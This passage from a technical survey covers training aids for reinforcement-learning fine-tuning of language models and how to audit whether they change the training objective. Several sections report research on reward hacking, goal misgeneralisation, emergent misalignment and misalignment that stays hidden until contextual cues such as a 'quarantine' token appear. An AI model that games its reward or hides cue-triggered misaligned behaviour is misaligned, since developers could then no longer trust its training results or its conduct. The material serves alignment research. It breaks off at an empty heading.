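Policy A is better on the original problem, but B scores higher under PrefixRL's objective. Setlur and colleagues used three prefixes per problem. Removing the prefixed problems before training ends would restore the base objective.

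The first condition requires only that the checker accept the solution. A wrong argument that happens to reach the right answer meets this condition, so the theorem protects the base objective but not necessarily the intended goal. The theorem also doesn't extend to new problems, because J covers only the training problems.

In the experiments, PrefixRL cut each solution at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. With equal total computation, including that used to find the solutions, Llama's final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher with PrefixRL than with a warm start followed by reinforcement learning. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, it was 12 points higher.

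Training on prefixed problems alone also improved performance on the originals, though more slowly when the prefixes were very long. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a policy that could finish every solution without being able to start one would score perfectly on the prefixed problems. The improvement must come from parameters that the two kinds of problem share.

### Hints that fade or wait for failure

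A hint can be much shorter than a prefix. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAGE, in which the learner reads a reference solution and writes a brief plan from it. SAGE first samples a group of responses without a hint. It adds a plan to the prompt and samples again only if all of them fail. The plan reveals more of the solution at each of up to three levels.

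SAGE gives a hint only when every attempt in a group fails. This takes nothing from the original training signal, since an all-wrong group would have contributed no update. Hints also become rarer as the learner improves. With groups of eight, a problem with a 1% pass rate triggers a hint 92% of the time, and one with a 50% pass rate only 0.4% of the time. If the learner comes to solve every problem unaided, SAGE preserves the optimum in the limit. On a problem the learner never solves unaided, training keeps rewarding it for solving the problem with a hint, which is a different task.

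The update must also treat the hint as part of the prompt. Liao and colleagues tested a version that sampled responses with the hint but calculated their probabilities without it, so the update no longer matched the policy that generated them. Average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%.

SAGE-Light, a faster version of SAGE, strengthens a problem's hint whenever the learner solved that problem less than 35% of the time in the previous pass through the data. The published rule never weakens a hint, so once a problem has a hint, it has one until training ends. SAGE-Light took 53% of SAGE's training time and scored 0.4 to 1.1 points lower in mathematics.

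MOER gives the learner the expert's entire reasoning for the first 50 updates, then gradually shortens this prefix to 10%. If the learner's completion is wrong, MOER replaces it with the full expert solution. It then trains the learner to imitate the prefix and whatever follows it, with a strength that depends on the advantage. The expert's influence therefore falls more slowly than the prefix shortens. With a 10% prefix and 60% of completions failing, the expert supplies on average 0.4 × 10% + 60% = 64% of the reasoning.

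When failed completions were not replaced, training collapsed, and the best saved version averaged 46.2% in mathematics instead of 49.1%. Because MOER always keeps some of the prefix and imitates expert text, it can still bias the optimum of a limited model.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The first three rows come from Liao and colleagues and the last two from Zhong and colleagues, who used about three times as many training problems.

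| Learner | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | LUFFY | SAGE | MOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8% | 21.9% | 14.7% | 23.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 41.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8% | 68.7% | 60.6% | 70.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | – | 41.5% | – | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.0% | 45.5% | 48.4% | – | 49.1% |

SAGE and MOER reached the same score on the one learner tested with both, so these results don't favour either way of withdrawing help. SAGE scored only 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than reinforcement learning alone and took 2.3 times as long to train.

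### When the expert is worse than the learner

A permanent imitation loss limits a learner that could outperform its expert. In the earlier example with an expert that is right 20% of the time, a weight of μ = 0.5 limits the best policy to 45% accuracy, even if the learner could be right every time. A warm start from the same expert or an imitation loss that fades to zero keeps the target at 100%.

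Methods that weight demonstrations by reward are safer. If a LUFFY group contained one wrong expert solution and seven correct attempts by the learner, the expert solution's advantage would be −0.875, and training would push the learner away from it. But LUFFY and MOER use only solutions that a checker has accepted, so an expert that often fails supplies fewer demonstrations.

PrefixRL doesn't require an expert better than the learner, since its solutions can come from the learner's own rare successes. The learner can also abandon the approach a prefix suggests. On one problem, many prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in about 90% of its completions. That share fell steadily during training, while the model increasingly used an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had initially appeared in under 2% of responses. The same change occurred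 when the model attempted the problem without a prefix.

A strong expert can also harm a learner's performance if their styles are far apart. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's mathematics average fell from 65.8% to 41.5% after SFT on DeepSeek-R1 solutions, and to 60.6% after training with LUFFY. Liao and colleagues attribute LUFFY's instability to the mismatch between the two models.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of style by replacing DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker expert whose responses were closer to those of their small Llama learner. Tool-use scores rose from 76.1% to 77.7% for a warm start followed by reinforcement learning, and from 77.6% to 78.1% for CHORD with a fading μ. The score for CHORD with token weights changed little, from 78.5% to 78.3%, perhaps because this method already gave little weight to the tokens the learner was least likely to produce.

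## Why a preserved optimum does not settle what the trained model does

The same proof showed that both versions of PBIM left the optimal policies unchanged, but in the key-and-door task described earlier, the agent learned to reach the goal with one version and never did with the other. A theorem about the optimum describes the result of perfect training. Real training stops early and runs on code that may break the theorem's conditions. It also produces only one policy when several are equally good, and people then use the model in situations that the training data never covered.

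### Training stops before the optimum

A poor potential can slow learning, but even with a perfect one, an agent may fail to learn the task in a fixed number of training steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used each state's true value as its potential on a 25 × 25 grid. When the entries in the Q-learning table started at 0, the agent soon learned the route. When they started at 1 or −1, it still hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps.

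The starting values matter because the first update raises an action's entry only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value Q₀. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, that threshold is 0.05. Suppose a correct move raises the potential from 0.50 to 0.55. Its shaping reward is 0.95 × 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.0225, so its entry falls and the agent turns to other actions. Subtracting 1 from every non-terminal potential adds 0.05 to the shaping reward of every move that doesn't end the episode. The correct move now gets 0.0725 and its entry rises, while standing still gets 0.025 and its entry falls.

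The subtracted constant does not change which policy is optimal, as long as terminal potentials stay at zero. Müller and Kudenko measured its effect on learning with tables and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network instead of a table.

| Task and base reward | Learner | Amount the constant adds per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 at the goal | Table | Matched to the starting values | Converged quickly |
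| The same | Table | Any other tested value | Did not converge in 250,000 steps |
| Cart Pole, 1 per step | DQN | 0 or less | Faster learning and a better policy than without shaping |
| The same | DQN | Above 0 | Score close to zero |
| Mountain Car, −1 per step | DQN | 0 or 1 | Solved reliably, with the best policies at 1 |
| The same | DQN | Any other tested value | Not solved reliably |

The DQN results average ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where the agent must keep a pole upright, γ was 0.99, so adding 1 to the reward at each step means subtracting 100 from every non-terminal potential. Dropping the pole then moves the agent from a potential near −100 to zero, which immediately gives it a reward of about 100. Keeping the pole up is still optimal, but an untrained agent encounters this large reward first, which probably explains the collapse.

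A similar problem appeared on the grid when every step gave a reward of -1. The matching constant made some runs converge very quickly. Others kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time, because ending an episode in any state earned a large shaping reward.

### When the code breaks the proof's conditions

A changing potential can break the cancellation when the code rescores stored experience. Suppose an agent can reach the end of a task in two steps, through A for a reward of 1 or through B for a reward of 0.8, with γ = 1. The agent collects its experience while every potential is 0. Later the developer's potential for B rises to 0.5, and the code rescores the stored moves.

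| Potential of B used in the stored moves | Total through A | Total through B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on arrival, 0 on departure | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 on arrival, 0.5 on departure | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 on arrival, 0 on departure | 1 | 1.3 |

In the last row, the code has updated only the arrival potential, so the worse route now looks better. Learning methods that add up rewards over several steps have the same problem if they mix versions of the potential within one sum.

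The learner faces a moving target whether stored moves are rescored with the current potential or keep their original potentials. If they keep the originals, a training batch mixes moves from many periods, each scored with a different potential. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice works better, and could not tell from the published description whether the method that takes potentials from vision-language models rescores both halves of each stored move.

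Some training code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which can also let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop, as in the bicycle simulation. Suppose an agent climbs from a potential of 0 to 2 in two equal moves and drops back in one, with γ = 1. The shaping rewards are +1, +1 and −2, which add up to zero. Clipping changes the −2 to −1, so the agent gains 1 each lap.

Running normalisation divides rewards by a measure of their recent spread, which changes during training. An agent that gains 0.5 for arriving when the divisor is 1 and loses 0.5 for leaving when the divisor is 2 keeps 0.25 instead of 0. Some versions also subtract a running average, which adds or removes a constant at every step and so favours longer or shorter episodes. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately, and normalising them separately where appropriate.

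A numerical test of the theorem can pass even when one of the theorem's conditions is broken. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as a potential and check the theorem on a task with three states. Two forward moves end the task and earn a reward of 1, while the other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 0.9. That policy stayed best under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the reward.

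However, when the potential was 1 everywhere, they calculated a shaped value of 0.71, which equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the terminal state's discounted potential, which should have been zero. If the terminal state's potential had been −2, finishing would have been worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, excluding the starting potential that all policies share. Moving forward and back forever would have been worth −0.47, so the best policy would never have finished.

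### Which optimal policy training selects

When several policies are optimal, a training aid can select one of them without changing the set of optimal policies. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a KL penalty that fades to zero. With finitely many states and actions, the penalised optimum approaches the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the reference policy. The result requires at least one optimal policy whose divergence is finite.

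In the earlier example of a tie, the starting model gives one right answer 15% of the time and the other 5%, and training with a KL penalty keeps this three-to-one ratio. The table compares this split with those produced by other kinds of training.

| Training | Share of the first right answer | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 25% |
| KL penalty that fades to zero | 75% | 25% |
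| Entropy bonus that fades to zero | 50% | 50% |
| Reward alone, stopped at 99% accuracy | 97% | 3% |

The last row assumes that the model has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient. The gradient for each right answer is proportional to its current probability, so the more common answer gains probability faster and crowds out the other. If the starting probabilities were reversed, the other answer would dominate, so a warm start can determine which correct method the model ends up using, even though the demonstrations are no longer part of the objective. A real network shares parameters between answers, so the final probabilities would differ.

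The way a penalty fades also matters when a response takes several steps. Suppose the reference model begins with word A half the time and word B half the time, and reaches a right answer in 90% of cases after A and 10% after B. With an ordinary fading KL penalty, the final policy begins with A 90% of the time. Jhaveri and colleagues propose calculating the value of each action under a much weaker penalty than the one used to choose actions, with both fading to zero. Their policy begins with A half the time, because a right answer is still possible after either word. Both policies are always right, but the second keeps more variety.

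### Policies that tie in training and differ afterwards

Two policies can behave identically on all the training data and differ elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal.

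To check what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. In another experiment, an agent was trained with rewards for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, including ones it couldn't use.

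Later tests support the CoinRun result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The trained agent ran right past coins.

More varied training data reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

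Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach the intended goal. Suppose an agent must find cheese that is in the corner of 99% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner earns 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.99, which is 0.01 below the optimum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore end with this policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, the policy averages only 0.10.

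Their remedy changes the objective. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and training minimises that shortfall. They prove that any policy within ε of the best worst case is also within ε of optimal on every mix of the available mazes. In experiments, current versions of this method reduced misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training but didn't eliminate it. The method also needs reliable rewards in the unusual mazes.

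Earlier training stages can influence behaviour in new situations too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one training stage, and the other 96 had a second, usually with a different goal. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects.

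The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes tended to follow shape more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour, choosing the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

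### Inoculation prompting

Changing only the training prompt can change what a language model carries over to deployment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any change to the prompts, the model learned both habits. When they put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered general questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

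In both runs, the model learned to reproduce the same responses. The loss doesn't specify what the model should do when the system prompt is missing, so its behaviour in that case depends on how it generalises. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious more generally. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly weakened this effect on three datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt that described the code's hidden errors also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not.

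A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a similar result from training that favoured playful, brief answers. The training prompts asked for brevity, and when that request was removed, the model kept almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

The method depends on finding a prompt that brings out the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to do so, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. Asking it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. The method can also suppress traits the developer wants. In one experiment in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), inoculating against playfulness also made it harder for the model to learn empathy.

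The model may also keep the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues found that the test prompt "You write insecure code" could still make their inoculated models broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave such behaviour in place but hidden until certain cues appear in the context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that puts an invented "quarantine" token in the training prompts. Without a cue, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on questions like those in training and 0.17 on others. The scores rose to 0.51 and 0.37 when the test prompt mentioned quarantine, and to 0.43 and 0.33 when it mentioned a simulation. The goblin habit also spread beyond its training prompt, so training a trait under one system prompt doesn't reliably confine it to that prompt.

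### What the guarantee still excludes

A proof that an aid preserves the optimum still rules out one kind of failure, in which better optimisation makes the model worse on the base objective. With the first section's permanent bonus of 2 for wrong answers, for example, further training raises the total reward while accuracy falls to zero. With valid potential-based shaping, any improvement in the shaped return improves the base return by the same amount. Hounwanou and colleagues write that a poor potential "can only slow learning, not corrupt the fixed point".

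This difference helps a developer decide how to respond to a disappointing result. If the aid preserves the optimum and the code meets the proof's conditions, more training or a better potential may help. But if the aid has replaced the objective, more training makes the result worse.

Better optimisation can also rule out some unintended goals, but only if pursuing them earns a lower return in training than pursuing the intended one. If ignoring the coin lowers the average training return by 0.02, an agent within 0.01 of the optimum can't be ignoring it. But when the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that ignores it can be exactly optimal, and further training on the same levels won't correct this.

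## How to audit a fine-tuning pipeline for changed objectives

To audit a pipeline, a developer can write down the base objective, list everything else that affects training, judge whether each item changes the objective, note the condition that judgment depends on, and test that condition.

The base objective needs enough detail to settle later disputes. For example, it could be "the average pass rate on these 10,000 prompts, counted equally, with one answer of at most 8,000 tokens per prompt" rather than "solve mathematics problems." An auditor needs the prompt weights to tell whether a prompt filter changed the objective, and the number of answers per prompt to tell whether a diversity bonus is an aid or part of the goal.

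The list should include every reward term, loss term, filter, reference model, data source and normalisation step, with its strength at the start and end of training. It should come from the code that ran, not from the paper the code follows, because the two can differ. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train language-model agents on household tasks in a text simulation, with four attempts per group. On paper, GRPO compares the four attempts, but Wang's code compared the individual steps of all four, up to 200 values at once. This raised the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14, and Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9.

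Each verdict should include the condition it depends on, such as "preserves the objective as long as the potential is zero at the end token", so that whoever edits the code next knows what not to break.

### Which changes to a reward matter

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave the resulting behaviour unchanged. Which changes qualify depends on what has to stay the same.

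If only the set of optimal policies matters, many changes are harmless. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that were optimal under R₁. Ψ is then the best attainable value under the new reward.

Fewer reward changes are harmless when training includes an entropy bonus or KL penalty of fixed strength. Potential shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged, but rescaling the reward can change it. (Moving reward between the random outcomes of one action is also harmless if the average stays the same, but text generation has no such outcomes.) In the earlier example with a KL penalty of β = 1, doubling the reward raises the best policy's pass rate from 40% to 65%, just as halving β does.

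The ranking of all policies, good and bad, survives potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. For a language model that receives one score per response, this means

R₂(x, y) = c · R₁(x, y) + b(x),

with the same positive c for every prompt and any constant b(x) for each prompt. This is the equal-total rule plus a change of scale. An aid that meets it is safe for a model of any capacity and for training that stops early. GRPO's division by the standard deviation fails it, because it in effect gives each prompt its own c.

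### Checking totals and fitting a potential

The easiest test applies the equal-total rule to logged data. The developer samples several complete responses per prompt, adds up the reward the aid gave each one, including any at the end token, and measures the spread of these totals within each prompt. If the spread is zero, the aid preserves the optimum. If it is smaller than the reward gap between right and wrong answers, right answers still score higher.

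This test covers only the responses in the sample. A model may not start padding its solutions until training step 500, so the sample should include some handmade extremes, such as an empty response, one that repeats a single solution step and one padded to the length cap. The test also doesn't cover how the update uses the rewards, which can matter more than the reward totals.

For rewards paid at each step, the developer can also look for a potential that explains them. This means choosing values of Φ that minimise the sum of

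[F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)]²

over the logged moves, with Φ fixed at zero wherever an episode ends. In the two-state loop from the section on potentials, the valid shaping reward pays 0.45 for moving from A to B and −0.5 for either move out of B. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5 fits all three payments exactly. The plain bonus of 0.5 for each arrival at B has no exact fit. The best attempt is Φ(A) = −0.32 and Φ(B) = −0.05, and it leaves errors of 0.22, 0.24 and −0.05 on the three moves. The same fit catches a missing γ.

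A large error doesn't prove harm in the task. No Φ exactly fits a bonus of 0.2 in that loop either, yet the agent did best by going to the goal. A small error can be just as misleading if Φ is a large network that has memorised the log.

For text, a potential that can take any value at each partial response will fit every step reward perfectly if the log has only one response per prompt. If the log has several responses per prompt, fitting the potential only repeats the test of totals. The fit adds information when the potential depends on only a few inputs, such as a verifier's score, or when an agent returns to the same states.

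### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A developer who has both the base reward and the training reward as code can compare them without training anything. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using distance measures for this when the true reward is available.

Plain correlation is a poor measure because harmless shaping can destroy it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first puts each reward into a standard form:

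C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all chosen independently at random. A potential that adds reward for entering s′ subtracts the same amount, before discounting, from every move out of s′, so the two effects cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

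For example, an agent can stay in state A, stay in state B or move between them, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The base reward is 1 for each step that ends at B. One training aid adds potential-based shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −1, and another adds a bonus of 2 for staying at A.

| | Base reward | With the potential | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
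| B to A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Standard form, same order | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, −0.95, −0.05, 0.05 |
| Plain correlation with the base | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| EPIC distance from the base | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

Plain correlation barely distinguishes the two aids, but EPIC shows that the potential changes nothing and that the bonus nearly reverses the reward. With the bonus, the best policy stays at A forever and earns no base reward.

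Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits regret, which is the base return an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward. The limit is proportional to the distance, to 1/(1 − γ), and to a factor K, which grows when the chosen moves under-represent those the best policies make.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, showed that EPIC's limit can be very loose compared with the range of returns a task allows. Their own family of distances, also called STARC, is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it bounds the worst-case regret from below as well as above. One version uses the standard form

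E[R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)],

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy. It then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the remaining difference. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates of the distance between two rewards can be far too high when they are computed from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues applied random potential shaping to a reward, which leaves the true distance at 0, but their estimate was 0.90. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the reward was 1.71. An estimate above zero may be only noise, so an auditor needs to compare it with the estimate for a reward known to be equivalent.

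Neither measure carries over directly to language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that RLHF usually does not discount rewards (γ = 1), so the factor 1/(1 − γ) in EPIC's guarantee is infinite. EPIC also scores impossible moves, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for moves unlike its training data. In text, almost every random pair of partial responses is an impossible move.

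As a simple substitute, an auditor can subtract each prompt's average from both rewards and correlate the results. For a whole response, the reward minus the prompt's average is the advantage under the fixed policy, which is the standard form in STARC. If the correlation is exactly 1, the two rewards meet the condition R₂ = cR₁ + b(x) on the sampled responses.

The weakness is the same as in the test of totals. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one very rare, worthless response, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.999 on the starting model's responses, so the distance is only 0.025. Yet the policy with the highest reward always gives that response.

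### Tests on outputs and training runs

To find out whether a reward favours a particular feature, the auditor can score responses to the same prompt with and without that feature. OpenAI used this method to trace the habit of mentioning goblins to one reward. Natural pairs can differ in other ways, since a response that mentions a goblin may also be livelier. Editing the word in or out of a single response avoids this problem, but can produce odd text that the reward model scores unreliably. The auditor also needs to check word counts by reading the uses in context. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in its data were legitimate.

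The test's main limitation is that somebody has to suspect the feature first. It also can't show whether a habit will spread to prompts where the reward doesn't apply, so OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt.

Removing an aid late in training tests its effect on the policy. The developer copies a checkpoint, continues training one copy with the aid and the other without it, and compares them after the same number of steps. If the aid was holding the model at a biased optimum, the copy without it should move away from that optimum. For instance, if a KL penalty with β = 0.5 was holding a model at a 65% pass rate, the pass rate should rise once the penalty is removed.

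A lack of movement is weaker evidence, because a model whose next-token choices are nearly certain samples too few alternatives to learn from, even if the objective has changed. Wang's agents reached a state of near-zero success, and none of the tested interventions got them out of it. Movement can also occur when the final objective is unaltered. In Montezuma's Revenge, scores fell as the exploration bonus faded, even though the fading restored the original objective. Running each copy with several random seeds helps separate such effects from noise.

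Finally, the developer should measure the base objective alone, on held-out prompts in their original proportions, with no hints, bonuses or penalties. A total reward that rises while the base score falls is the clearest sign of a changed objective. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses this idea in an automatic warning for grid-world tasks. The warning fires when the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The paper calls this rule a heuristic, and it gave false alarms on simulated running tasks, where the reward is continuous and nothing counts as success.

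Gleave and colleagues point out that judging a reward by the trained policy can mislead in two ways. Training may fail to optimise a good reward, which makes it look bad, or the test environment may not expose the mistakes in a bad one. Suppose users prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent chooses A and passes every test while A is available, but chooses C over B once it isn't.

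### When aids interact

Two training aids that each pass when tested alone can still change the objective when combined. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is often one of the two, because it enlarges whatever reward differences remain within a group.

Wang's experiment isolates the effect. At each step, the agents earned a reward for predicting their next observation, equal to 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. These rewards totaled at most 0.1 per episode, while completing the task earned 10. The shaping theorem didn't strictly apply because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions, but an auditor who checked only the reward totals would have found nothing alarming.

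In the household simulation, every run that kept both the prediction reward and the division collapsed. The agents settled into situations they could predict perfectly, so prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success approached zero. When all four attempts in a group failed, they differed only in small terms such as the prediction reward, and the division scaled that difference up to full size. Coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all left task success at or below 1%. Removing only the division restored success to the level of training without the prediction reward.

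Wang recommends tracking how much of the variation within each group comes from the added term. This is easy to record because the terms enter the reward separately, although Wang's own runs logged only batch averages.

Length penalties have the same problem, which led Arora and Zanette to drop the division. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) penalised only the text a model writes after it first reaches its final answer, and only in right responses. Rather than drop the division, they switched from GRPO to DAPO, which discards groups where every answer is right. Under GRPO, the penalty's coefficient cancels in those groups, but it still had some effect, presumably through groups with both right and wrong answers. A penalty of 0.0002 per token gave 4% higher accuracy than one of 0.0005.

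Another remedy is to multiply the correctness reward by a length score instead of adding the two. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that length then has no influence when the correctness reward is zero, as in a group of wrong answers. Length still affects the rewards in a group of right answers.

The division can also hide differences between rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two responses scored on two yes-or-no criteria in *GDPO*. If one response meets neither criterion, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both. Their method normalises the rewards separately before adding them, which restores the distinction. But each reward's influence then depends on its own spread within the group, so the developer still isn't training the model on the weighted sum they wrote down.

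Dropping the division does not always help. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the model trained without it learned to make correct calls but failed to converge on the required format. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division helped with noisy scores from a reward model and made little difference with sparse, reliable rewards. For diversity bonuses, the division's effect rises and falls with group size. Gao and colleagues found no formula for this effect, so they had to compute it numerically for each case.

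### An invented pipeline

Consider a pipeline whose base objective is the average pass rate on the 10,000 mathematics prompts described above. It uses GRPO in groups of eight with the following aids, all of which stay on until training ends:

- GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation.
- A KL penalty with β = 0.05, in GRPO's usual form, ties the model to its starting version.
- Every response loses 0.02 per thousand tokens.
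- Before training, a filter removes the 3,000 prompts that the starting model solved eight times out of eight.
- The 2,000 hardest prompts, 20% of the total, always come with the beginning of an expert's solution.

| Aid | Verdict | Condition to test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Preserves if there is a shared optimum, otherwise biases | The model can solve every prompt at once | Final pass rate on each prompt, and a comparison run without the division |
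| KL penalty | Biases | The bias is small enough to accept | The estimator and its place in the code, runs at several values of β, and a late removal |
| Length penalty | Biases | Shorter answers don't cost accuracy | Totals within each prompt, length's share of the variation in each group, and a late removal |
| Filter | Biases, by up to 30 points | The model keeps solving the removed prompts | Pass rate on those prompts at every checkpoint |
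| Expert prefixes | Biases, by up to 20 points | The skill carries over to unaided attempts | Pass rate on the same prompts without prefixes, and a final phase without them |

The filter and the prefixes leave the largest gaps in the objective. Ignoring the two penalties, a model that solves all 10,000 prompts gets the same training score as one that fails the 3,000 removed prompts and can finish the 2,000 hardest solutions but not start them, even though the second model's base score is 50%. Training is unlikely to produce such a model, because skills carry over between prompts, but only an evaluation on those 5,000 prompts can confirm this.

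The filter also removes many prompts on which the model could still improve, because a prompt that the starting model gets wrong one time in ten has a 43% chance of passing eight times in a row. The PrefixRL theorem doesn't cover prompts that always come with a prefix. Adding the original prompts without prefixes would fix that, and a final training phase on all 10,000 original prompts would fix both problems.

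The auditor has to know which version of the KL penalty is running. GRPO's usual version has the same optimum as forward KL. If the starting model gets a one-token answer right 20% of the time, the forward KL formula puts the best pass rate at 96%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards enlarges only the reward's part of the update, so in groups of eight the reward and the penalty balance at about 98.5% instead. Removing that division for an unrelated reason would therefore strengthen the penalty relative to the reward, even with β unchanged.

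The length penalty changes most when combined with other training aids. A response can lose at most 0.16 before it reaches the cap, so right answers always outscore wrong ones. The penalty is intended to trade 2 percentage points of pass rate for every thousand tokens saved. The next table shows the trade the update actually makes, assuming that response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens and don't depend on whether the answer is right.

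| Pass rate on the prompt | Without the division | With the division | With the division, discarding all-right and all-wrong groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 18 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 2 points | 18 points | 1.2 points |
| 99% | 2 points | 32 points | 0.2 points |

At a pass rate of 90%, 43% of groups contain only right answers, so only length differs within them. The update then allows nine times the accuracy loss the developer intended for the same reduction in length, and halving the penalty's coefficient would hardly help. Discarding those groups makes the penalty weaker than intended on easy and hard prompts, which is the safer error here.

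Testing every combination of the five aids would take 32 training runs. A smaller plan takes seven: one with all five aids, five that each leave out one aid, and one that leaves out both the division and the length penalty, the pair most likely to interact.

### What developers disclose

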